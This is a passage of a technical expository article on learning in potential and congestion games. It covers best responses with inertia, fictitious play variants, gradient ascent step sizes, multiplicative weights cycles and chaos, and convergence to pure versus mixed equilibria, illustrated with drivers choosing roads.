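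The cycle occurs because the actions form two chains, and in each chain the players take turns responding to each other. One starts with Row's response in round 1 to Column's action in round 0, followed by Column's response in round 2, and so on. The other starts with Column's response in round 1 to Row's action in round 0. Without ties, the finite improvement property implies that each chain ends at a pure equilibrium. If one ends at (a, b) and the other at (a′, b′), actual play alternates between (a, b′) and (a′, b). For the two drivers, the chains end at the two equilibria where they use different roads, so play alternates between the two profiles where they share one.

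Play settles only if both chains end at the same equilibrium, which is unlikely when there are many actions. A profile is an equilibrium if its potential is the highest in its row and column. If each player has 50 actions, this has probability 1/99, so the 2,500 profiles include about 25 pure equilibria on average. The chains also end quickly. The potential a chain has reached is already the largest of many random draws, and the next player compares it with a new set of draws. If none of them is higher, the chain ends. The probability of this is just over 1/2 at the first comparison and about 2/3 at the next.

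Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also ran simulations with normally distributed payoffs, varying the correlation between players' payoffs from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). They sampled 10,000 two-player games with 50 actions per player and found two-cycles at least 90% of the time when the correlation was 0.9 or more. With 500 actions, a correlation of 0.75 was enough to reach that rate.

With three players the result reversed. In samples of 1,000 games with 50 or 100 actions per player, simultaneous best responses reached a Nash equilibrium with probability close to one when payoffs were highly correlated. The same happened with four players and 50 actions each. In the three-player games with 50 actions, play took under 100 rounds when the correlation was at least 0.9. A softmax policy gradient method, in which players shift their probabilities gradually, often needed several thousand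 iterations but reached slightly better equilibria. The result for three or more players has not been proved yet, and the two-chain argument doesn't apply because each player now responds to more than one opponent at once.

I don't think the three-player result is reassuring about traffic, because random potentials lack the structure that roads have. If any number of drivers start together on one of two identical roads, all of them switch every round forever. Correlation also measures how close a game is to having identical payoffs, which is a narrower property than having a potential, as the prisoner's dilemma above shows.

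### Inertia

The two drivers will eventually take different roads if each sometimes hesitates to switch. Suppose a driver who wants to switch does so with probability 1/2 and otherwise repeats the last action. In each round that they share a road, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one of them moves, after which neither wants to move again. The chance that they still share a road after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. If they switched with probability 0.9, exactly one would move only 18% of the time.

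The same idea works in any finite potential game. Suppose each player who could gain switches to a better action with a probability between α and β, where 0 < α ≤ β < 1, and players who cannot gain stay put. In a game with n players, whenever play is not at an equilibrium, the chance that exactly one player moves is at least α(1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹. A run of such solo moves reaches an equilibrium in fewer steps than there are profiles, so from any starting point there is a fixed positive chance of reaching one within that many rounds. Since play can continue indefinitely, it reaches an equilibrium with probability one. Hesitation makes players take turns by chance, so nobody has to assign the turns. Gradual adjustment is another way to avoid the swap, even if everyone moves at once.

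### Joint strategy fictitious play

Inertia also works for players who respond to the whole history. Ordinary fictitious play is impractical in large games. With 100 drivers and ten roads, each driver would track 99 separate frequencies and average over 10⁹⁹ combinations of the others' choices. In joint strategy fictitious play, a player treats everyone else as one group and keeps only a running average V(a) for each action a, the payoff that action would have earned per round so far:

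Vₜ₊₁(a) = [t Vₜ(a) + uₜ(a)] / (t + 1).

Here uₜ(a) is the payoff a would have earned against the actions the others took in round t. The player chooses the action with the highest average. Each driver now needs to track only ten numbers, but must still know how long every road would have taken. With two players the rule is the same as fictitious play, so the example in which two players want to match but mismatch forever still applies.

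Marden, Arslan and Shamma (2009), in *Joint strategy fictitious play with inertia for potential games*, added hesitation. A player whose last action still has the highest average repeats it. Otherwise, the player switches to an action with the highest average with some probability, and repeats the last action the rest of the time. They proved that realised actions converge to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability one under three assumptions:

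- The game is finite and has a generalised ordinal potential.
- The switching probabilities stay between two fixed numbers strictly between 0 and 1.
- No player is ever indifferent between two actions, whatever the others do.

In that example, both players want to switch after the first round, (A, B). If only Row switches, play moves to (B, B). Row's weights on Column's A and B become 1 and 2.5, and Column's weights on Row's A and B become 1.5 and 2. Both players now favour B, so neither moves again.

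In general, players stay at an equilibrium once each player's equilibrium action also has the highest average payoff. Each further round there adds a payoff vector in which that action is again best, so its average remains the highest.

Proving that play reaches an equilibrium is harder, because a long history takes a long time to overturn. If players had to repeat a profile by chance until it outweighed the whole past, the probability of this would shrink towards zero as the game went on. Marden and colleagues avoid this by separating two kinds of repetition. While everyone's action still has the highest average payoff, the rule makes them all repeat it, so this repetition doesn't depend on chance, however long it lasts. Players need to repeat actions by chance only to outweigh the rounds in which someone kept an action that was no longer best on average, and the number of those rounds has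 a bound that doesn't grow with time. After that, any player who switches also improves their payoff against the others' current actions. There is a fixed positive probability that exactly one player switches, which raises the potential.

They also proved convergence for a version in which older rounds count for less. In a simulation of that version with 100 drivers, ten parallel roads and a switching probability of 0.5, traffic on each road fluctuated at first and then stabilised within 200 days. Swenson (2016) and three co-authors later proved a general theorem for best responses with inertia. It covers players who are unsure about the state of the world and can communicate only with their neighbours in a network.

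### Weakly acyclic games

Learning with inertia converges if, from each profile, some sequence of improving solo moves leads to a pure equilibrium, even if other sequences cycle. Games with this property are called weakly acyclic, and the condition is weaker than having a potential. In the following example, each player has three actions, A, B and C, and the game restricted to A and B is matching pennies.

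| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays C | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Players who improve one at a time can cycle through (A, A), (A, B), (B, B) and (B, A) forever, so no potential exists. But at (B, A) Row can also improve by switching to C, after which Column gains by switching to C too, and (C, C) is the only pure equilibrium. If Row picks at random among the improving actions, it eventually chooses C. A Row player who always plays the best response chooses C whenever play reaches (B, A), because C gives a payoff of 2 and A gives only 1.

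Milchtaich shows that a finite game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has a weak potential, a function that rises along at least one improving move from every profile that isn't an equilibrium. One such function is the negative of the number of moves in the shortest improving route to equilibrium. In the example, it is −2 at (B, A) and −4 at (A, B). Weakly acyclic games include every finite game in which players move in sequence and see all earlier moves, such as chess with a limit on its length. They also include games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding actions that are never a best response.

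Any game that is not weakly acyclic has at least one starting profile from which players making only improving moves can never reach a pure equilibrium, as *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) explains. *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024) accordingly describes weakly acyclic games as the largest class in which better responses with random inertia are guaranteed to converge.

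Marden, Arslan and Shamma extended their approach to this class with rules based on regret. Each player keeps a regret for every action, discounted so that older rounds count less. The player sometimes repeats the last action regardless of regret, and otherwise draws from the actions with positive regret. If no player is ever indifferent between actions, realised play converges to a pure equilibrium with probability one in every weakly acyclic game. With discounting, a fixed number of repetitions is enough to outweigh the past. Their proof doesn't cover regret matching with its usual undiscounted memory.

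Without a potential, convergence can depend on the order of moves and on whether players make better or best responses. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) recounts a result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that in random games with independent payoffs, two players and many actions, better responses reach a pure equilibrium with high probability if one exists, while best responses fail to. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues report from earlier work that with many players, best responses converge when players move in random order but generally fail to when they move in a fixed rotation.

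Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, found that if the number of players is large enough relative to the number of actions each has, best responses with inertia converge to a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. With four or more players, however, no rule of this simple kind converges to one in every such game.

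## Potential games when everyone adjusts at once

Taking turns and hesitating both stop drivers from swapping roads forever because they let a driver move alone. Players can also all move in every round, as long as each moves only a little. Each player's forecast is then slightly wrong instead of completely wrong, and if the steps are small enough, the potential still rises in every round.

To see how small the steps must be, suppose two drivers choose between two identical roads, and each driver's travel time is half the number of cars on their road. Each driver's time is 1 if they share a road and 1/2 if they don't. The first driver takes road 1 with probability p, the second with probability q. For the first driver, road 1 takes (1 + q)/2 on average and road 2 takes (2 − q)/2, so road 1 takes longer by q − 1/2. Under projected gradient ascent with step size η, p falls by η(q − 1/2)/2.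 If both drivers start with the same probability, their probabilities stay equal, and each round multiplies their distance from 1/2 by 1 − η/2.

| Step size η | Multiplier | Both drivers' probability of road 1, starting at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, … |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.45, … |
| 4 | −1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, … |
| 6 | −2 | 0.9, 0, 1, 0, … |

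When the step size is below 4, play approaches the mixed equilibrium at 1/2. At 4 it cycles, and at 6 the drivers soon swap roads every round, as they do under best response.

### The ascent inequality

Let Φ(x) be the expected value of the potential when the players use the mixed strategies x. Its slope with respect to the probability of one player's action a is that player's expected payoff from a, plus a constant that doesn't matter because it is the same for all of that player's actions. Players who follow their own payoffs are therefore all climbing Φ, even if they don't know it.

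Take one player first, and let Δ be the change in strategy, xₜ₊₁ − xₜ, with length |Δ|. Projected gradient ascent moves to the valid point nearest to the target xₜ + ηuₜ. Seen from that nearest point, the directions to the target and to any other valid point must form an angle of at least 90 degrees, or a move towards the other point would bring the player closer to the target. For the old strategy xₜ, this condition is

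(xₜ + ηuₜ − xₜ₊₁)·(xₜ − xₜ₊₁) ≤ 0.

Rearranging gives

uₜ·Δ ≥ |Δ|²/η.

The left side is the player's gain if nobody else moves, and it is at least 1/η times the squared movement.

Now let everyone move, and let |Δ|² be the sum of the players' squared movements. If the slope of Φ stayed the same along the way, Φ would rise by the sum of the individual gains, which is at least |Δ|²/η. But one player's payoffs change as the others move. Suppose the slope of Φ changes by at most L times the distance moved. The error in the forecast slope then grows from zero to at most L|Δ| over the course of the move, so the total error is at most half of L|Δ|². This gives

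Φ(xₜ₊₁) − Φ(xₜ) ≥ |Δ|²/η − L|Δ|²/2.

If η is at most 1/L, the loss term is at most half the gain term, and

Φ(xₜ₊₁) − Φ(xₜ) ≥ |Δ|²/(2η).

In the drivers' game L is 1/2, so this last inequality holds for step sizes up to 2. The one before it guarantees a rise for any step size below 2/L = 4, and the cycle in the table begins at exactly 4. With a step size of 1, the move from 0.9 to 0.7 would save each driver 0.08 if the other did not move, for a total of 0.16. The potential rises by only 0.12 because both drivers shift away from road 1 at once.

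L usually grows with the number of players. In 2022 Anagnostides and colleagues showed that it is at most the largest absolute value of the potential times the players' total number of actions. This bound can be far larger than L. In the drivers' game, Rosenthal's potential is at most 1.5 and there are four actions in total, so the bound is 6, while L is 1/2. But large games do need small steps. Suppose n drivers choose between two identical roads, where the cost of a road is the number of cars on it. If all the drivers start with the same probabilities as each other, each round multiplies their distance from 1/2 by 1 − η(n − 1). With 100 drivers, a step size above about 0.02 makes them overshoot by more each round.

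The argument depends on the sizes of the gains as well as their signs, so an ordinal potential is not enough. The argument still works with a weighted potential, because a player's weight has the same effect as changing that player's step size.

When players take turns, the loss term disappears. Φ is linear in each player's own strategy, so a solo move changes it by exactly the mover's gain, whatever the step size. Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that the same holds for FTRL when players take turns, and that FTRL with simultaneous moves satisfies the same ascent inequality for η up to 1/L. Under FTRL, xₜ₊₁ maximizes the payoffs summed through round t, minus the penalty, and xₜ does the same for the sum through round t − 1. Each therefore does at least as well on its own objective as the other would. Adding these two inequalities cancels the shared history and leaves only uₜ, and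 the curvature of the penalty supplies the |Δ|²/η term.

### From small movements to near-equilibria

The potential cannot rise forever. Adding up the ascent inequality over all rounds gives

|Δ₁|² + |Δ₂|² + … ≤ 2η × (highest potential − lowest potential).

The sum of the players' squared movements over all rounds therefore has a fixed limit. In the drivers' game the potential has a range of 1/2, so with a step size of 1 the limit is 1. No more than 100 rounds can have a movement longer than 0.1.

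The bound on the sum of squared movements also limits regret. It implies that the movements themselves add up to at most order √T, and Anagnostides and colleagues used this to show that regret under projected gradient ascent is also at most order √T, whereas mirror descent with a constant step size can normally have regret proportional to T. They also studied an optimistic version of multiplicative weights, in which players respond to twice the latest payoffs minus the previous ones. With a small enough constant step size, each player's regret in a potential game never exceeds a constant.

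To get from small movements to equilibrium, we need to know why a player would move slowly. A player using projected gradient ascent moves slowly if the actions in use pay almost the same and no unused action pays more, or if nearly all the probability is already on the best action. In both cases there is little to gain by deviating. For mirror descent in general, the same optimality condition as before, applied to an arbitrary alternative strategy z, gives

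uₜ·(z − xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1/η) (∇R(xₜ₊₁) − ∇R(xₜ))·(z − xₜ₊₁).

Suppose the regularizer R is smooth, meaning that its gradient ∇R changes by at most G times the distance moved. Two mixed strategies are never more than √2 apart, so the right side is at most √2·G|Δ|/η. The player's strategy in round t differs from xₜ₊₁ by Δ, which adds at most |Δ| times the length of the payoff vector to the bound. A player who moves by |Δ| could therefore have gained at most a constant times |Δ| by deviating in round t.

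The total squared movement is bounded, so the sum of the squared gains is too. By the earlier best-iterate argument, players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within O(1/ε²) rounds. This bound is usually very loose. In the drivers' game with a step size of 1, it is tens of thousands of rounds for ε = 0.01, but drivers who both start at 0.9 reach one in round 6.

The bound applies only to the best iterate because the players can use up the budget at any time. Suppose the drivers start at p = 0.501 and q = 0.5, again with a step size of 1. In round 1, neither can gain more than 0.0005 by deviating. But the gap between p and q grows by 50% each round. By round 16, p is about 0.72 and q about 0.28, and each driver could gain about 0.06 by deviating. From round 19 on, they use different roads with certainty. The drivers started near the mixed equilibrium, which they approach when p = q and move away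 from when p ≠ q.

A concave potential rules out such detours. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that the potential at the last iterate is then within a constant times 1/T of its maximum after T rounds. Finite games rarely have concave potentials, and even the drivers' game has a potential with two peaks. But the potential is concave in Fisher's market model, where buyers divide fixed budgets among goods.

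### Players with different rules, and the entropy case

The ascent argument still works when players use different rules. Each player's gain of |Δ|²/η comes from that player's own update, and L depends only on the game. Mirror descent needs only a regularizer curved enough that its slope changes at least as fast as that of half the squared length. One driver can use projected gradient ascent while the other uses multiplicative weights, and the potential will still rise. Candogan and colleagues had described the behaviour of players with different update rules as an open question even for potential games. In earlier proofs for no-regret rules, all players used variants of multiplicative weights.

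The 1/ε² bound also requires the regularizer to be smooth. Negative entropy, which produces multiplicative weights, is curved enough for the ascent inequality but is not smooth. The slope of x log x is log x + 1, which falls without limit as x approaches zero. A player can therefore move very slowly while still having much to gain.

Suppose Column always plays A in the coordination game with payoff 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, and Row plays A with probability one in a million. Row could gain almost 2 by switching to A. But with a step size of 0.1, one round of multiplicative weights raises Row's probability of A to only 1.22 in a million. Row takes about 70 rounds to reach one half, and would take longer from a smaller starting probability. So the potential rises and movement dies down, as before, but a round with little movement is no evidence of equilibrium. FTRL has the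 same problem with any regularizer because of its long memory.

### Multiplicative weights that converge at every step size

Multiplicative weights has two forms that textbooks often treat as interchangeable. Let c be the expected cost of an action, scaled to between 0 and 1, and let δ, also between 0 and 1, set the step size. The exponential form multiplies the action's probability by (1 − δ)ᶜ, and the linear form multiplies it by 1 − δc. Both then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. The rule used so far is the exponential form, with η = −ln(1 − δ). The two factors are almost equal when δ is small but can be very different when δ is large.

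Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, proved that the linear form of multiplicative weights converges in every congestion game for any constant δ that keeps the factors positive. Each player can have a different δ. The expected potential, measured as a cost, falls in every round unless play is already at a fixed point, so δ does not otherwise need to be small.

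The proof by Palaiopanos and colleagues uses an inequality due to Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon, which applies to polynomials in the players' probabilities with non-negative coefficients. If each probability is multiplied by the polynomial's slope in that probability, and each player's probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the polynomial rises unless nothing changes. Palaiopanos and colleagues constructed such a polynomial that equals a constant minus the expected potential, and whose slope for an action with cost c is 1/δ − c. Its coefficients are non-negative because no cost exceeds 1/δ. Multiplying by 1/δ − c gives the same probabilities after rescaling as multiplying by 1 − δc, so the linear rule is an instance of Baum and Eagon's procedure. The same inequality underlies the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard way to fit hidden Markov models to data.

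A fixed point of multiplicative weights need not be an equilibrium. If both drivers always take road 1, road 2 has probability zero and stays there, even though it is faster. To show that play converges to a Nash equilibrium, Palaiopanos and colleagues therefore needed to assume further that every action starts with a positive probability and that the fixed points are isolated. If the limit were not an equilibrium, some action with a vanishing probability would do better than the player's average. But near the limit the rule would raise that probability in every round, so it could not vanish.

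### Cycles and chaos from large steps

The exponential form has no such guarantee. Palaiopanos and colleagues tested it on the drivers' game above, with costs of half the number of cars and equal starting strategies. Write k for −ln(1 − δ). Since road 1 costs more than road 2 by p − 1/2, each round changes the log-odds of road 1, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

−k(2p − 1)/2.

Near p = 1/2, the log-odds change four times as fast as p, so each round multiplies a small distance from 1/2 by 1 − k/4.

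| k | δ | Multiplier near 1/2 | Play from equal starts near 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.5 | approaches 1/2 from one side |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.5 | overshoots, but by less each time |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −1.5 | overshoots by more each time |

At k = 10, drivers who both start at 0.6 move to 0.36, 0.70, 0.24, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.85, and eventually alternate between about 0.855 and 0.145. A cycle between p and 1 − p must reverse the log-odds in each round, so these two values solve ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.5(2p − 1). Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that almost every equal start leads to this cycle; the exceptions land exactly on 1/2.

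In this cycle, the drivers share a road about 75% of the time, and each has an average cost of about 0.88 per round. Given what the other driver does, always taking road 1 would have reduced that to 0.75, so each driver's regret grows by about 0.13 per round. The drivers' average strategy is exactly 1/2, the equilibrium strategy, but their actual strategies are never near it.

The linear form with the same δ does much better. At p = 0.6, road 1 costs 0.8 and road 2 costs 0.7. The linear factors are about 0.2 and 0.3, which cut the odds of road 1 from 1.5 to 1, so the drivers reach 1/2 almost exactly after one round. The exponential factors are e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁷, which cut the odds to 0.55. The linear form never overshoots. Near 1/2, it multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1 − δ/(4 − 3δ), which lies between 0 and 1 for every δ in this range.

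Unequal roads can produce worse behaviour than a cycle of length two. In a second example, the delay on road 1 is a quarter of the number of cars on it, the delay on road 2 is 1.4 times as long for the same number of cars, and δ is 1 − e⁻⁴⁰. Drivers with the same p are in equilibrium at p = 3/4. If they start at 0.4, they reach about 0.24 after three rounds, and if they start at 0.5, they reach about 0.997. Since the rule is continuous, some starting value between 0.4 and 0.5 must return exactly to itself after three rounds.

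Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that if a continuous rule on an interval has a cycle of length three, it has cycles of every length. It also has uncountably many starting points whose paths keep coming arbitrarily close to one another and separating again, which is called Li–Yorke chaos. The linear form still converges to 3/4 from equal starts in this game.

These examples are consistent with the ascent inequality, which covers the drivers' game up to k = 2. Their steps are so large that play is close to best response. At k = 10, if one action costs 1 more than another, a single round divides its weight relative to the other by about 22,000.

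They also depend on equal starts. If p is greater than q, the gap between the first driver's log-odds and the second's grows by k(p − q) every round. Starting at 0.60 and 0.59 with k = 10, the drivers behave as follows.

| Round | p | q | Chance of sharing a road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
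| 6 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The drivers at first drift towards the cycle and share roads more often, so the potential gets worse for two rounds. Then the difference between them grows and they settle on different roads. The same calculation shows that players who start with different strategies also drift apart in the chaotic game. Equal starts are plausible, however, since two copies of one program would normally begin with the same strategy.

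### A rule with no step size

Regret matching plus has no η to keep small, and it can overshoot badly. Suppose both drivers start with a score of 0.1 for road 1 and 0 for road 2, so both take road 1 with certainty. After one round the scores are 0.1 and 0.5, and the probability of road 1 drops to 1/6. The probability then rises to 0.46 and 0.48, and approaches 1/2 without overshooting again.

The overshooting stops because the scores have grown. Payoffs change each score by a bounded amount, and the strategy is proportional to the scores, so it changes only a little when they are large. The length of the score vector therefore acts like 1/η. In 2025 Anagnostides and colleagues proved that this length never shrinks, and that it grows whenever the player has something to gain by deviating. Players who stay far from equilibrium therefore take smaller and smaller steps, until the potential rises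 in each round.

Growing scores also slow convergence, because the guaranteed rise in the potential is inversely proportional to the length of the score vector. In the worst case, this length grows like √T and regret matching plus needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. If each player's regret stays bounded, it needs only on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Regret therefore determines how fast this rule converges, although low regret alone does not guarantee convergence.

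### Games with changing states

The ascent argument extends to Markov games, in which the players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the next state. A strategy is a policy that gives action probabilities for every state, and each player wants to maximise their expected sum of discounted payoffs. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) defines a Markov potential game as one with a function such that, whenever one player changes policy, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's expected sum.

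A Markov game can have a potential in every state but none for the game as a whole. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails in a first state, where nobody earns anything. If they match, they move to a state in which Row receives 1 from Column. Otherwise, they move to a state in which Column receives 1 from Row. Payoffs within each state don't depend on the actions taken there, so each state is trivially a potential game. But the whole game is matching pennies, which has no potential. Leonardos and colleagues also constructed Markov potential games in which some states are zero-sum.

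If all players use projected gradient ascent on their own long-run payoffs, their joint movement is the same as gradient ascent on the potential. With small steps, the potential rises and the total squared movement is bounded, as before. But a player's long-run payoff is no longer linear in their own policy, so a point where the gradient vanishes might not be a best response. Leonardos and colleagues showed that, with the other policies held fixed, a player's gradient points to an improvement whenever that player could still gain. Players therefore reach an ε-Nash policy within order 1/ε² rounds. If they must estimate gradients from sampled play, this rises to order 1/ε⁶, and each player must keep a small probability on every action so that the estimates don't become too noisy.

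The gradient for an action in a given state is proportional to how often play visits that state (*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, 2022), so players can be slow to learn what to do in rarely visited states. Natural policy gradient corrects for this, and in its basic form amounts to multiplicative weights on the long-run values of actions. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves last-iterate convergence to Nash policies for a small enough constant step size, but gives no rate. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a rate of order 1/ε, the same as for a single learner, assuming that players can evaluate policies exactly and that the best action beats the next best by some margin, called the suboptimality gap.

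## Pure or mixed limits, and what players must observe

The ascent inequality shows that small steps bring actual play towards the set of equilibria, but not which equilibrium it reaches. Drivers approach the mixed equilibrium if they start with equal probabilities, but end up on different roads if their starting probabilities differ slightly. Ending up on different roads is the typical outcome, and it still occurs when players have quite limited information about payoffs.

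### Mixed equilibria are saddle points

Take the coordination game that pays 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, and let a and b be the amounts by which p and q exceed their mixed-equilibrium value of 1/3. The expected payoff, which is also the potential, becomes

2/3 + 3ab.

The potential rises if both players move in the same direction from the mixed equilibrium and falls if they move in opposite directions, so the equilibrium is a saddle point. Under projected gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies a + b by 1.15 and a − b by 0.85. The players therefore converge to the mixed equilibrium only if a + b is exactly zero, that is, if p + q = 2/3. If p + q starts 0.001 too high, it is about 0.27 too high after 40 rounds, and the players are moving toward (A, A).

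The same happens in larger games because the potential is linear in each player's own strategy. When each player has two actions, the Hessian is a table of the potential's second derivatives, with a row and a column for each player who mixes. The linearity makes its diagonal zero. The Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero. So unless all the eigenvalues are zero, the potential curves upwards in some direction and downwards in another. The same argument works when players have more actions.

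### What "almost every" leaves out

Theorems about pure limits usually cover almost every game and almost every starting point. The exceptional starting points form a set with zero area, or zero volume in larger games, like the line p + q = 2/3. A starting point drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of falling in such a set. But two copies of the same program may start exactly in one, as the drivers do when p = q.

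The exceptional games have an exact coincidence in their payoffs. The usual condition for excluding them, due to the economist John Harsanyi, is that every equilibrium is regular. With two actions per player, this means that no player who uses a pure strategy has an equally good alternative, and that the Hessian of the potential for the players who mix is invertible. A regular pure equilibrium is therefore strict. If the values of the potential are drawn from a continuous distribution, the game is regular with probability one.

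Real games can have coincidences by design, however. Suppose three drivers choose between two identical roads, where the delay in minutes is the number of cars on the road. If driver 1 takes road 1 and driver 2 takes road 2, driver 3 waits 2 minutes either way, so any mix by driver 3 gives an equilibrium. If the drivers use multiplicative weights, and drivers 1 and 2 start out nearly certain of their roads, their probabilities of taking the other road shrink geometrically. Driver 3's gains from preferring one road then add up to a finite total, so driver 3 settles on a mixed strategy. This happens from a set of starting points with positive volume. If one road were slightly shorter, driver 3 would eventually settle on that road.

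### Multiplicative weights in congestion games

*Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* (Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos, 2009) gives a test that separates these cases. A Nash equilibrium is weakly stable if, for any two players who mix, fixing one on any single action from their mix leaves the other indifferent among the actions in their own mix. The two drivers' mixed equilibrium fails because if one driver takes road 1 for certain, the other strictly prefers road 2. The three-driver equilibrium passes because only one driver mixes.

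The test works because if fixing one player's action breaks another's indifference, the Hessian's entry for that pair is not zero. The Hessian is symmetric with a zero diagonal, so any non-zero entry gives it an upward direction, along which play escapes.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that multiplicative weights with small step sizes brings the distribution of play to the set of weakly stable equilibria in every congestion game, even if players have different step sizes. This guarantee covers most rounds. If the cost of each road is random and independent of the others, the weakly stable equilibria are all pure with probability one. Cohen and colleagues report a stronger result by Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras for two-player coordination games, where multiplicative weights itself converges to a pure equilibrium from almost every start unless the payoffs are degenerate.

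Low regret alone guarantees none of this. Kleinberg and colleagues point to load-balancing games, where players distribute jobs over machines. Some of these games have correlated equilibria exponentially worse than any Nash equilibrium, and no-regret players could stay at one. In *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014) studied large populations sharing roads. They found that average play converges to equilibrium under rules with low discounted regret, and that actual play also converges if the rule approximates the replicator dynamics, as multiplicative weights does with suitably shrinking steps.

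The replicator dynamics is the continuous-time limit of multiplicative weights. The probability of action a grows at the rate

x(a) [u(a) − x·u],

so actions that pay more than the player's average gain probability. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, proved that in congestion games with linear delays it converges to a single equilibrium, even where equilibria form a continuum, and that almost every start leads to a weakly stable one. They also measured how often each equilibrium wins. In the stag hunt, a standard coordination game, one pure equilibrium attracts 73.6% of starting points, the other attracts 26.4%, and the mixed equilibrium attracts only the curve between them. The same figures hold for the game that pays 2 and 1, in favour of (A, A). About a quarter of random starts thus end at the worse equilibrium.

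### Best responses in continuous time

Fictitious play also has a continuous-time version, in which each player's strategy x moves steadily towards a best response:

rate of change of x = BR(x) − x.

Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) proved in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games* that, in almost every potential game and from almost every starting point, best-response dynamics converge to a pure equilibrium at an exponential rate. Christopher Harris had conjectured this rate.

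The proof is difficult because best responses jump, which makes it impossible to linearise the process around a mixed equilibrium. In the coordination game, suppose Row starts at p = 0 and Column at q = 1/2. Row's best response is A and Column's is B, so p rises and q falls until both equal 1/3 at time 0.41. Both players are then indifferent and may stay there for any length of time before leaving in either direction, so the equation no longer determines what happens next.

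Swenson and colleagues based a proof on this behaviour. Near a mixed equilibrium, the potential differs from its equilibrium value by at most a constant times the squared distance, but it rises at a rate proportional to the distance. A path that converges to the equilibrium must therefore arrive in finite time, as in the example. But the process cannot bring a set of starting points with positive volume to a single point in finite time, so the set of starts that lead to mixed equilibria has zero volume. In the coordination game, these starts lie on two line segments, p = 1 − 2q and q = 1 − 2p.

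These strategies correspond to the frequencies in fictitious play, which change by about 1/n in round n. Continuous time therefore grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, and an exponential rate in continuous time becomes an error of order 1/n in the frequencies. The actions themselves can converge faster, since fictitious players whose frequencies are near a strict equilibrium keep playing exactly its actions.

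The theorem doesn't carry over to round-by-round fictitious play. The earlier game in which both players earn 1 for matching is regular, yet the players mismatch forever from a large set of starting weights. This happens whenever Row's starting weight on A exceeds that on B by an amount between 0 and 1, and Column's starting weight on B exceeds that on A by an amount in the same range.

Randomising the choices removes this trap. In smooth fictitious play, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(V/λ), where V is the action's expected payoff against the frequencies so far and λ sets the amount of randomness. *Smooth Fictitious Play in N×2 Potential Games* (Swenson and Poor, 2019) shows that in almost all potential games with any number of players and two actions each, if λ is small enough, the frequencies converge with probability one to a point near a pure equilibrium.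 This holds from every starting point, because the randomness moves play off any exceptional path.

The limit is near the pure equilibrium rather than exactly at it because the players never stop randomising. In the coordination game with λ = 0.5, players who settle near (A, A) each keep choosing B about 2% of the time, so their actions do not converge even though their strategies do. A smaller λ brings the limit closer to the pure equilibrium.

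### Noisy payoffs for every action

In the results so far, apart from some on sampling, players know exactly what payoff each action would have given them. Cohen and colleagues weakened this assumption in two stages. Their players use multiplicative weights with step size ηₙ proportional to 1/n^b in round n. Players may also explore by ignoring their scores with probability f and choosing uniformly at random. The game is a potential game in which small changes to the payoffs neither create nor destroy equilibria. In each case below, the mixed strategies themselves converge with probability one.

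| What each player sees | Exploration | Step-size exponent b | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noisy payoff for every action | none | above 1/q, at most 1 | Nash equilibrium |
| Only their own realised payoff | fixed f | above 0, at most 1 | approximate equilibrium, closer for smaller f |
| Only their own realised payoff | f shrinks to zero | above 1/2, at most 1 | Nash equilibrium |

In the first case, a player sees what each of their actions would have earned against the others' realised actions, plus an error. The errors must have mean zero given the past, and large errors must be rare. Specifically, for some q above 2, the probability that the squared error exceeds z must be at most a constant times 1/z^q. Normally distributed errors satisfy this condition for every q, so b can be as small as one likes.

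The proof compares play with the replicator dynamics. As the steps shrink, the errors average out over many rounds and the strategies closely follow the continuous path, along which the potential rises. Play therefore approaches the points where the replicator dynamics does not move. There are finitely many such points, so play converges to one of them. As with the linear rule in congestion games, some of these points are not equilibria, and Cohen and colleagues rule them out as possible limits in a similar way.

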